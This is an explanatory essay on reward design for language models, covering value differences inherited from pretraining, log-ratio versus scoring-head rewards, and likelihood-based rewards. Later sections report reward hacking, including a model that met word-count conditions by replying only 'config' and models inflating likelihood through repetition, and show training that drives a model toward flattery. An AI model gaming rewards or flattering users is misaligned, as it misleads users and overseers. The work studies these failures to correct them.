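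Jiang and colleagues present the Norm Bank as a record of people's judgements and don't endorse those judgements as correct. They compare it to a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's moral judgements and looks for patterns. Rawls's later idea of reflective equilibrium also requires people to revise their judgements, which nobody asked the crowdworkers to do.

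Testing for considered approval would require labels from before and after such a revision. The informative cases would be those where most people changed their minds. If ICM's labels or a probe's rankings matched people's revised judgments there, that would be much stronger evidence than any accuracy reported so far.

A useful variation on the human-rights test would be to run ICM on the claim "People would prefer A to B at first" and then on "People would prefer A to B after thinking it over". A corpus contains many accounts of people changing their minds, so a base model might well label the two claims differently. Researchers would need the revised human verdicts to tell whether the second set of labels was any closer to what people actually conclude.

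## Value differences that reward models inherit from pretraining

Pretraining can affect a reward even when developers collect preference labels, because they rarely build a reward model from scratch. They usually take a post-trained language model, add a scoring head (a list of weights that turns the final activations into one number) and train the combined model on annotators' choices. Those choices don't settle every score, so the underlying language model affects which values score highly as well as how accurately the reward model predicts annotators.

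### "Freedom" and "love"

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten public reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models were based on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. In that pair, the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" for the Gemma-based model and "freedom" for the Llama-based one.

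Two models could differ like this by accident, so Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again in 2026 with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This time they scored words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list has 263 words about either agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "love"). The other has 2,040 words about five moral concerns.

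When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the distributions were bell-shaped, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, whereas a model that gave agency words high scores in any context would rank them highly there too. Some differences in moral words did not reverse. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both questions, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both, so these differences are weaker evidence about values.

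Even the clearest difference is a matter of degree. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues tested the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion list, all single tokens in both vocabularies, by log-probability as answers to the 54 prompts. The post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal. So did the base versions, which had not been trained on preferences.

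These log-probabilities measure how likely a base model is to give each word as an answer, so the words it is more likely to give tend to score higher in reward models from the same family. But the evidence is a matching pattern across three stages, and the base-stage evidence comes from only two models.

A log-ratio reward compares two language models more directly, but junk tokens would crowd both ends of a raw ranking. The vocabularies of Llama and Gemma share about 85,500 tokens, and neither model would ever give most of them as an answer. The correction that Christian and colleagues use is the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

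$$\text{MWLR}=\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ is its probability under the second. The table applies the formula to a junk token and to the invented poem model before and after its extra training on writing workshops. It treats each reply as one token.

| Response | $p$ | $q$ | Log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk token | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.9 | 0.000000003 |
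| Kind honesty | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Flattery | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.20 |

Training the first model on the weighted score, unlike training it on its log-ratio reward, would not produce the second model. The weighted score is better understood as a list of where the two models' answers visibly differ.

To check that MWLR finds real differences, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "tradition". They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original using eight formulas. Four of them, including MWLR, ranked all ten words highest. When the prompts no longer matched the training format, MWLR tied with one other formula. They chose MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

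When the post-trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were compared, "Freedom" was the token with the highest score in Llama's favour (0.50). "Love" (−0.39) and the asterisks that mark bold type (−0.51) were at the other end of the scale, in Gemma's favour. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The score for the asterisks shows that likelihoods also reflect formatting habits, which are not values.

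### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differed in more than the language models they were built on, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. The datasets were Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

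With Skywork, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and lowered "decision". The labels evidently contained some information about how to balance agency and communion, but not enough to override the starting point. The source of the data mattered little, but the amount mattered more, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference.

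That figure may not hold for other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow at all on Skywork and remained with 106,000 pairs. The developer of the "LOVE" and "freedom" models had used more than 630,000 pairs, but with a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. However, Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and tracked the gap with a single prompt. Training all the weights might remove more of the gap.

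The difference may last partly because preference pairs contain little information about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and classified their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the models' stances quickly. One dataset of chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Preference training usually changed stances much less, because the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same ones. It could also change stances when the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed clearly different values.

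Bhatia's experiments measured what models write, not how reward models score, but the same explanation applies to reward models. When an annotator picks the better of two answers to a programming question, the choice shows nothing about how they value freedom or love, so it provides no training signal to change how the reward model ranks those values.

### Common words score higher

Likelihood may also affect reward models in a simpler way. Christian and colleagues (2025) tested whether more frequent English words get higher scores. They repeated the test controlling for sentiment, because pleasant words are generally more common. The table shows how many of the ten reward models scored frequent words significantly higher.

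| The prompt asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect for the two positive prompts but none of it for the negative one. The effect also has exceptions. For example, one of the top answers for the "LOVE" model was "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012.

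Christian and colleagues suspect that the frequencies carry over from pretraining. The bias could also come from annotators. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper behind The Decoder's article on typical answers, argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which would put the bias in the labels. Checkpoints from reward-model training could help separate the explanations, because a bias from pretraining should be present at the start and one from the labels should grow during training.

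Verdicts can have this problem too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language models acting as judges favour text from their own model family. The judges also predicted that text better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, although the study doesn't establish whether predictability causes it. Predictability and verdicts don't always change together, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

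### Why a scoring head generalises better

If trained reward models contain traces of likelihood, a developer might skip the scoring head and compute rewards from a model's own probabilities. Razin and colleagues compared the two designs using the same language models and preference pairs. The rewards computed as log-ratios of probabilities generally did worse on new wordings than those from a scoring head.

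They trace the problem with log-ratio rewards to what a single training step changes. Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment counts against the explanation that such a reward has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them, because the model recognised valid routes without being able to produce any.

Suppose that an annotator prefers "lovely" to "awful" as a one-word reply to a good poem. A training step raises the logit of "lovely" by 1, lowers that of "awful" by 1 and leaves the others alone. With invented starting probabilities, the result is:

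| Reply | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Delightful | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| Dreadful | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.48 |
| Awful | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.48 |

"Delightful" and "dreadful" now have the same reward, because both simply lost probability to "lovely". A scoring head would behave differently. Its score for a new reply changes according to how closely the activations for that reply resemble those for the chosen reply rather than the rejected one:

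$$\Delta r(\text{new})\propto h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})$$

When training raises the score for "lovely", the score for "delightful" also rises if the model represents the two words similarly. Razin and colleagues prove that, when activations stay fixed and training responses are one token long, a log-ratio reward has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs in which neither reply appeared in training. Under the same conditions, a scoring head can rank these pairs correctly if the activations separate good replies from bad ones.

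Longer responses can push the log-ratio reward's accuracy below chance. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The scoring head and the log-ratio reward both learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring head was right every time and the log-ratio reward about 2% of the time, so raising the reward for one way of agreeing had lowered it for the others.

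The difference was smaller with UltraFeedback. This table gives average accuracy across six language models.

| Test data | Scoring head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Log-ratios did better on mathematics and code but worse on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences. A log-ratio reward averaged 55.4 on that benchmark, while four conventional reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0, though those models were also trained differently.

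Razin and colleagues trained every reward on preference labels, so their results concern the form of the score, not imitation itself. Still, removing the reference model, which leaves a plain likelihood, did not close the gap in generalisation. A model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" about a response generalised like the scoring head. Verdict probability therefore has a practical advantage over response likelihood, regardless of what each one measures.

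The scoring head's reliance on activations probably also explains how it inherits values. It can score "delightful" and "lovely" similarly only because pretraining placed the two words close together, and pretraining may have arranged "freedom" and "love" differently in Llama and Gemma.

### Whose values the difference reflects

Meta and Google offer Llama and Gemma to much the same public, and neither company designed its model for people who especially value freedom or love. If log-probabilities measured an approval that people share, two models trained on enormous corpora should agree apart from noise, and larger models should agree more closely. Instead, the gap between "freedom" and "love" mostly grows with model size. Either at least one model's log-probabilities misrepresent what people approve of, or people share no common ranking of freedom and love.

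The second possibility is plausible for this prompt, because thoughtful people can rank freedom and love differently. Disagreement about two good things doesn't show that the models would disagree about cruelty to a poet.

A defender of likelihood can also reply that people from different cultures, and the people who write different sources, endorse different things. A corpus with more political writing may come from people who put freedom first, and one with more family blogs from people who put love first. Each model could then be right about what its own corpus's writers endorse. This fits the idea that considered approval belongs to particular people, but the defender has to give up the claim that likelihood measures shared approval. A developer who picked a language model would also be picking whose approval counts, without knowing whose it was.

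The reply also holds only if the difference comes from the authors, but it could come from the training recipe, such as how a company filters its text or how often it repeats some of it. Neither Meta nor Google has published the full corpus behind these models, so outsiders can't check.

Existing comparisons with people don't settle the matter. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with 12,515 volunteers who had made about 1.8 million choices on a website between pairs of things, people and ideas. The models' rankings agreed with the volunteers' on roughly 65% of pairs and with each other's on roughly 78%, so the models shared some departures from the volunteers' rankings. The volunteers ranked "Breathing" about 16th of some 7,500 items, while its average rank across the models was 321st, as one would expect if writers seldom mention breathing. But the volunteers also saw pictures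 and weren't a representative sample. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups and found poor alignment with several of them. The cultural reading would gain support if Llama-based models consistently matched some groups and Gemma-based models matched others.

To test this directly, researchers could train small models on text from known sources, changing only the training recipe in some runs and only the text in others. If changing only the recipe produced a gap between "freedom" and "love", the values of the people who wrote the text couldn't explain it.

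If the gap tracked the pretraining text, researchers would still need to ask the people who wrote it whether, after reflection, they put freedom or love first, and compare their answers with how often they write about each. The useful sources are those where the two measures conflict. Members of a legal forum, for example, might write mostly about freedom but put their families first when asked. If a model trained on their posts ranked "freedom" above "love", it would have learned how often they write about these values rather than which one they endorse.

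## What happens when responses are scored and trained by likelihood

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward mainly by using it to pick the better of two answers and to train a model on mathematics problems. It did well at both. But in most of these tests the better answer was the correct one, so we can learn little from them about cases like the friend's poem, where people may endorse something other than what they usually write.

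### Picking the better answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) supplied the pairs for the first test. Many benchmarks pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both good and bad. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and bullet points. Every good version is compared with every bad version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

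In the hard comparisons, the bad answer has the more elaborate style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Skywork, which has 8 billion parameters, is the best of the trained reward models that Li and colleagues list. The last column shows results for the verdict method, applied to the same model that supplied the endogenous reward.

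| | Endogenous reward | Skywork | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| Easy comparisons | 86.9 | 89.0 | 70.7 |
| Same style | 74.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Hard comparisons | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Reported average | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

The lead of 0.1 points isn't meaningful, because the two averages seem to weight the subjects differently. If the four subjects count equally, as they do in Skywork's 70.1, the endogenous reward gets 71.5. If every prompt counts equally, the endogenous reward gets about 70.3 and Skywork about 72.1. The endogenous reward still comes impressively close for a score without any preference training of its own.

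The chat result is evidence about factual accuracy rather than conversation, because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts that involve factual knowledge and made the bad answers by having GPT-4o insert an error into a correct one. An inserted error may be unusually easy to detect by likelihood, since the text before it was leading to something else. In mathematics and code, where the bad answers were GPT-4o's own mistakes, the endogenous reward did only slightly better than guessing.

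The safety pairs test whether a reward favours refusing to explain how to make a bomb and answering a harmless question about killing an enemy in a video game. The scores came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal is already the likely response. That training could account for much of the 91.2%, and the experiment can't show how much pretraining contributed. Scoring the same pairs with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B would have been a better test of the theory.

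Style also strongly affects the endogenous reward. Its accuracy falls by 37.5 points between the easy and hard comparisons, while the verdict method's falls by only 12.9, and the verdict method is more accurate on the hard comparisons. A plausible explanation is that Qwen usually writes long, formatted answers, so it assigns their openings a very high probability, and Li and colleagues give the opening tokens the most weight. This could outweigh the drop in likelihood that comes with every extra token.

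Instructions can change which answers the endogenous reward scores highly. On a set of preferences from different professional fields, it gave the preferred academic answer the highest score 76.9% of the time when the instruction was academic and 32.0% when it was about literature and art.

### Training on mathematics

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key, using rewards from a frozen copy of the model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva.

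*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes how a model can improve by learning from its own probabilities as sharpening, which means shifting the model towards responses it already scores highly. This helps if those responses are better than the ones it usually gives. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the right answer to 73%. But if the most common answer is wrong, enough sharpening will make the model give only that answer.

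Some of the gain may also come from tidier output. In an example from Li and colleagues, the original model drifts into writing Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution.

Training with an answer key still seems to help more. *RLPR* reports MATH-500 scores of 77.1 and 80.8 for two Qwen2.5-Math models trained with rule-based answer checking. Li and colleagues' model scored 67.4. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring methods differed.

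### What optimisation does to the probabilities

The effect of training on the endogenous reward depends on what else the objective contains. Let $\hat\pi$ be the original model and $\pi$ the model in training. Leaving out the term for the prompt, a reply $y$ earns $\alpha\log\hat\pi(y)$. If training keeps the entropy bonus from the theory, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\alpha\log\hat\pi(y)]+\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

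KL, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible policy is therefore the original model, so training has nothing to improve. This is expected because inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is already optimal.

Without the bonus or any penalty, the best policy gives the single most probable reply every time. With the usual drift penalty, of weight $\beta$, the objective becomes

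$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\alpha\log\hat\pi(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The formula behind log-ratio rewards then gives the best policy:

$$\pi(y)\propto\hat\pi(y)\exp\left(\frac{\alpha\log\hat\pi(y)}{\beta}\right)=\hat\pi(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the invented poem model changes as follows:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Exponent | Flattery | Kind honesty | Cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
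| Before training | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 101 | almost 1 | about $10^{-45}$ | about $10^{-116}$ |

Real training, including Li's at a penalty weight of 0.01, stops long before such an optimum, and the extra weight on early tokens makes the formula approximate. But sharpening still makes the most common reply more common, and it never changes how the replies rank by frequency.

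In the invented survey about the poem, 20% of people endorsed flattery on reflection, 75% endorsed kind honesty and 5% endorsed cruelty. Before training, the model's reply has a 33% chance of matching what a randomly chosen person endorses. Training lowers that chance to 26% at $\beta=1$, and it approaches 20% as the penalty weakens.

The number of ways each kind of reply is phrased can reverse this result. In the earlier example, flattery was split over fourteen phrasings and honesty over two. With that split, an exponent of 3 makes honesty more than twice as common as flattery.

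Repeating the process strengthens the sharpening. If developers used the trained model as both the reward and the reference for a second round, again with $\alpha=\beta=1$, the exponent would rise from 2 to 4 and flattery would reach 98%.

Human preference labels don't necessarily prevent this, since annotators tend to favour typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* models an annotator's reward as the true quality of a response plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under a base model. The optimum then contains the same exponent, $1+\alpha/\beta$. The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, using responses that raters had judged equally correct. One model in the paper gave the same pun about getting mugged all five times it was asked for a joke about coffee.

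### Why Theorem 2 guarantees an improvement

Li and colleagues' Theorem 2 seems to conflict with all this. It compares the original model with $\pi^{RL}$, a model trained to maximise the endogenous reward. Both may earn less of the true reward $r^\star$ than the corpus's authors, $\pi^E$. With $V$ for expected true reward, the theorem limits these losses, up to constant factors:

$$V^{\pi^E}-V^{\hat\pi}\lesssim H^2\varepsilon\qquad V^{\pi^E}-V^{\pi^{RL}}\lesssim H\varepsilon$$

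As in Theorem 1, $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in log-probability. The first limit grows with the square of the length because mistakes accumulate in imitation. One odd token puts the model in a context that is rare in the corpus, where it may make further mistakes. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second.

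The theorem doesn't contradict the result about the entropy bonus, because $\pi^{RL}$, the model that always gives the most probable response, maximises the reward without that bonus. The proof that this model does nearly as well as the people who wrote the corpus, or better, assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational in pursuing $r^\star$. If they are, the endogenous reward and the true reward are nearly equal, apart from a constant, on every response to a prompt, so maximising one nearly maximises the other.

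In the poem example, the model matches its corpus perfectly, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. Under the premise, the true reward of each reply is then the log of its frequency, so flattery is best. Changing the model so that it always flatters raises the average true reward from −0.75 to −0.36. But if the true reward is the share of people who endorse a reply, the same change lowers the average from 0.33 to 0.20. The training therefore counts as an improvement only under the assumption about the authors.

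Even with the premise, the theorem doesn't prove that the model trained by reinforcement learning has the smaller loss, because it compares only worst-case limits. It also leaves the entropy bonus out of the losses, although the premise says that the authors pursue it along with $r^\star$. If we include the bonus, the original model's loss is exactly $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^E)$, which is at most $\alpha H\varepsilon$. That limit also grows in proportion to length, so the advantage of reinforcement learning disappears.

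### Formulaic writing and a correction

In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied the endogenous reward to essays, stories and other open-ended writing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a collection of good writing, then used the average log-probability of a response under that model as the reward for further training. Language models judged the results.

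Most scores rose a little. The literature and arts score, for example, went from 63.1 to 64.6, though a score for creative text generation fell from 85.8 to 84.7. The model's entropy also dropped, and its writing became more repetitive and formulaic. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias. They also prove that, without a penalty, choosing each token to maximise this reward always selects the most probable one.

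Likelihood didn't identify the best sentences either. Three language models picked out excellent sentences from a large set of outputs. Those sentences got an average reward of −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 for ordinary sentences.

Their correction adds a log-ratio to the reward. With $\pi_b$ for the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_s$ for the model after it, each token earns

$$\log\pi_s+3\,(1-\pi_s)^2\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

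The squared factor is close to zero for tokens that the fine-tuned model was almost certain to write, so they gain little from the correction.

The poem model from earlier, before and after extra training on writing workshops, shows the effect. The table treats each reply as one token.

| Reply | Before | After | Log-probability | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.95 |
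| Kind honesty | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.27 |
| Cruelty | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

Flattery is still the most likely reply, but honesty now has the higher reward because the workshops made honesty more probable. The correction therefore gives more influence to whoever selected the fine-tuning texts. If they had chosen greeting cards, the correction would probably favour flattery.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the corrected reward raised the score for literature and arts to 67.8 and gave the excellent sentences a higher average than the ordinary ones (−0.80 against −0.93). When the researchers removed the log-probability and kept only the correction, the model's score on long-form writing fell from 83.1 before reinforcement learning to 76.2. The log-probability evidently helped keep the text coherent, even though it couldn't be used alone to identify the best writing.

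### Repetition and a bounded bonus

Likelihood can also reward text that hardly anyone would write. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on requests with conditions a program can check, such as putting an emoji after every sentence. Rewarding only these conditions led to empty answers. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, replied only "config".

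Yoon and colleagues reasoned that a good response should also be a likely answer to the request without the conditions, so they added a bonus based on the response's average log-probability per token, given the request alone. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10, and length is in tokens.

| Reward | Conditions met (%) | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
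| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Conditions only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Conditions plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Conditions plus bounded bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus produced even worse answers than the conditions alone. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation. The model learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its answers fell from 0.71 to 0.18.

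Repetition raises the average log-probability because a phrase becomes very predictable once it has appeared a few times. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −1.5, adding 300 tokens of repetition at −0.05 each raises the average to −0.41. The sum would fall from −150 to −165, so repetition would not raise the total used in Li's theory. But a plain sum favours short answers, which is one reason developers use averages.

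The bounded bonus avoids rewarding ever higher likelihoods. Before training, the model answers each request once with the conditions and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper bounds of a range. A response whose likelihood falls within the range earns a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one condition. A response below the range earns only the reward for the conditions it meets, and a response above it normally earns nothing.

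Both bounds were necessary. Without the lower bound, quality fell to 2.16 and answers shrank to 106 tokens. Without the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and answers grew to 780 tokens. Across five model settings, the full method raised the share of conditions met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept average quality about the same (4.51 before, 4.59 after).

This approach uses likelihood to check that a response is still a normal answer. It relies on the original model to answer the request well without conditions. For the poem, that model's normal answer would usually be flattery, so the bonus would preserve flattery too.

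Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood bonus with a bonus for responses that a language model judged to be good. With a stronger judge, this led to higher quality scores than the bounded bonus in both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95). The judge had an advantage because it used the same prompt as the final evaluation, and the bounded bonus did better on most other measures. As in Wang's study, models rated the quality, so neither study directly tests what people would approve of.

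### When someone has already supplied the answer

Likelihood is much safer as a reward when it measures the probability of an answer that someone has already vetted. In *RLPR*, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the method swaps that answer for the dataset's reference answer. The reward is the average probability of the reference answer's tokens, minus their average probability without the reasoning. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, slightly above the 52.6 it reached when the reward came from checking answers by rules.

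*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares several rewards of this kind. On a set of mathematics problems, using the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 17.1% to 43.3%, about as much as rewarding correct answers directly (42.7%). The log-probability reward also made the model less likely to be confidently wrong.

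These rewards use the same logarithm as the endogenous reward but have the opposite effect on variety:

- The endogenous reward takes replies from the model in training and scores them with a fixed model. The highest average comes from always giving the fixed model's favourite reply.
- A log-probability reward for reference answers takes replies from a dataset and scores them with the model in training. The highest average comes from matching the dataset's frequencies.

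If 75% of the reference replies to poets were kindly honest, 20% flattering and 5% cruel, a model trained on their log-probability would ideally produce replies in the same proportions. Those proportions would match what people endorse because somebody had chosen the references that way.

The method helps less when the answers are long. On mathematical proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and it predicted the reference proofs no better than a model simply fine-tuned on them. Results on general instructions were similar. Replies to a poet are more like these tasks than like short mathematics answers, so training with this reward would probably amount to ordinary imitation of good examples. That may be adequate, but someone has to write or select the examples.

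### Adding occasional human corrections

Li and colleagues did not test their proposal to correct the endogenous reward with occasional feedback from people or rules. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how strong the feedback would have to be.

Suppose that people give honest replies an extra reward of $c$ on a fraction $f$ of prompts about poems, and that the model treats all such prompts alike. Honesty becomes more common than flattery only if

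$$fc>(\alpha+\beta)\log\frac{0.70}{0.25}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so a bonus slightly above 2 is enough if people comment on every prompt. If they comment on one prompt in a hundred, the bonus has to exceed 200, because likelihood rewards flattery on all the others. A reward model that learned from the comments could apply them to every prompt, but then developers would be training on preferences again, with fewer labels.

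The mixture is more promising where likelihood is usually right and people need to correct only a few mistakes, as may be the case with facts. It is less suitable for correcting a habit that runs through a whole class of replies, because the corrections then have to outweigh the main reward in almost all of them.

The experiments on conditions and emojis suggest giving likelihood a smaller role. Yoon's likelihood bonus could not exceed 0.1, while meeting the conditions earned up to 1, and the answers still deteriorated. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales the differences in reward. When all the responses meet the conditions equally well, even a small difference in likelihood can determine which ones the algorithm reinforces. If likelihood were the main reward, it could determine this much more often.

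A better mixture would probably use feedback from people as the main reward and likelihood, within bounds, to keep the text coherent. Developers could collect fewer labels by concentrating on prompts where the model's most likely reply has a low verdict probability. For example, the poet's prompt would be a good one to show to a person if the model's most likely reply is "It's wonderful" but the model also predicts that people would call that the wrong thing to say.
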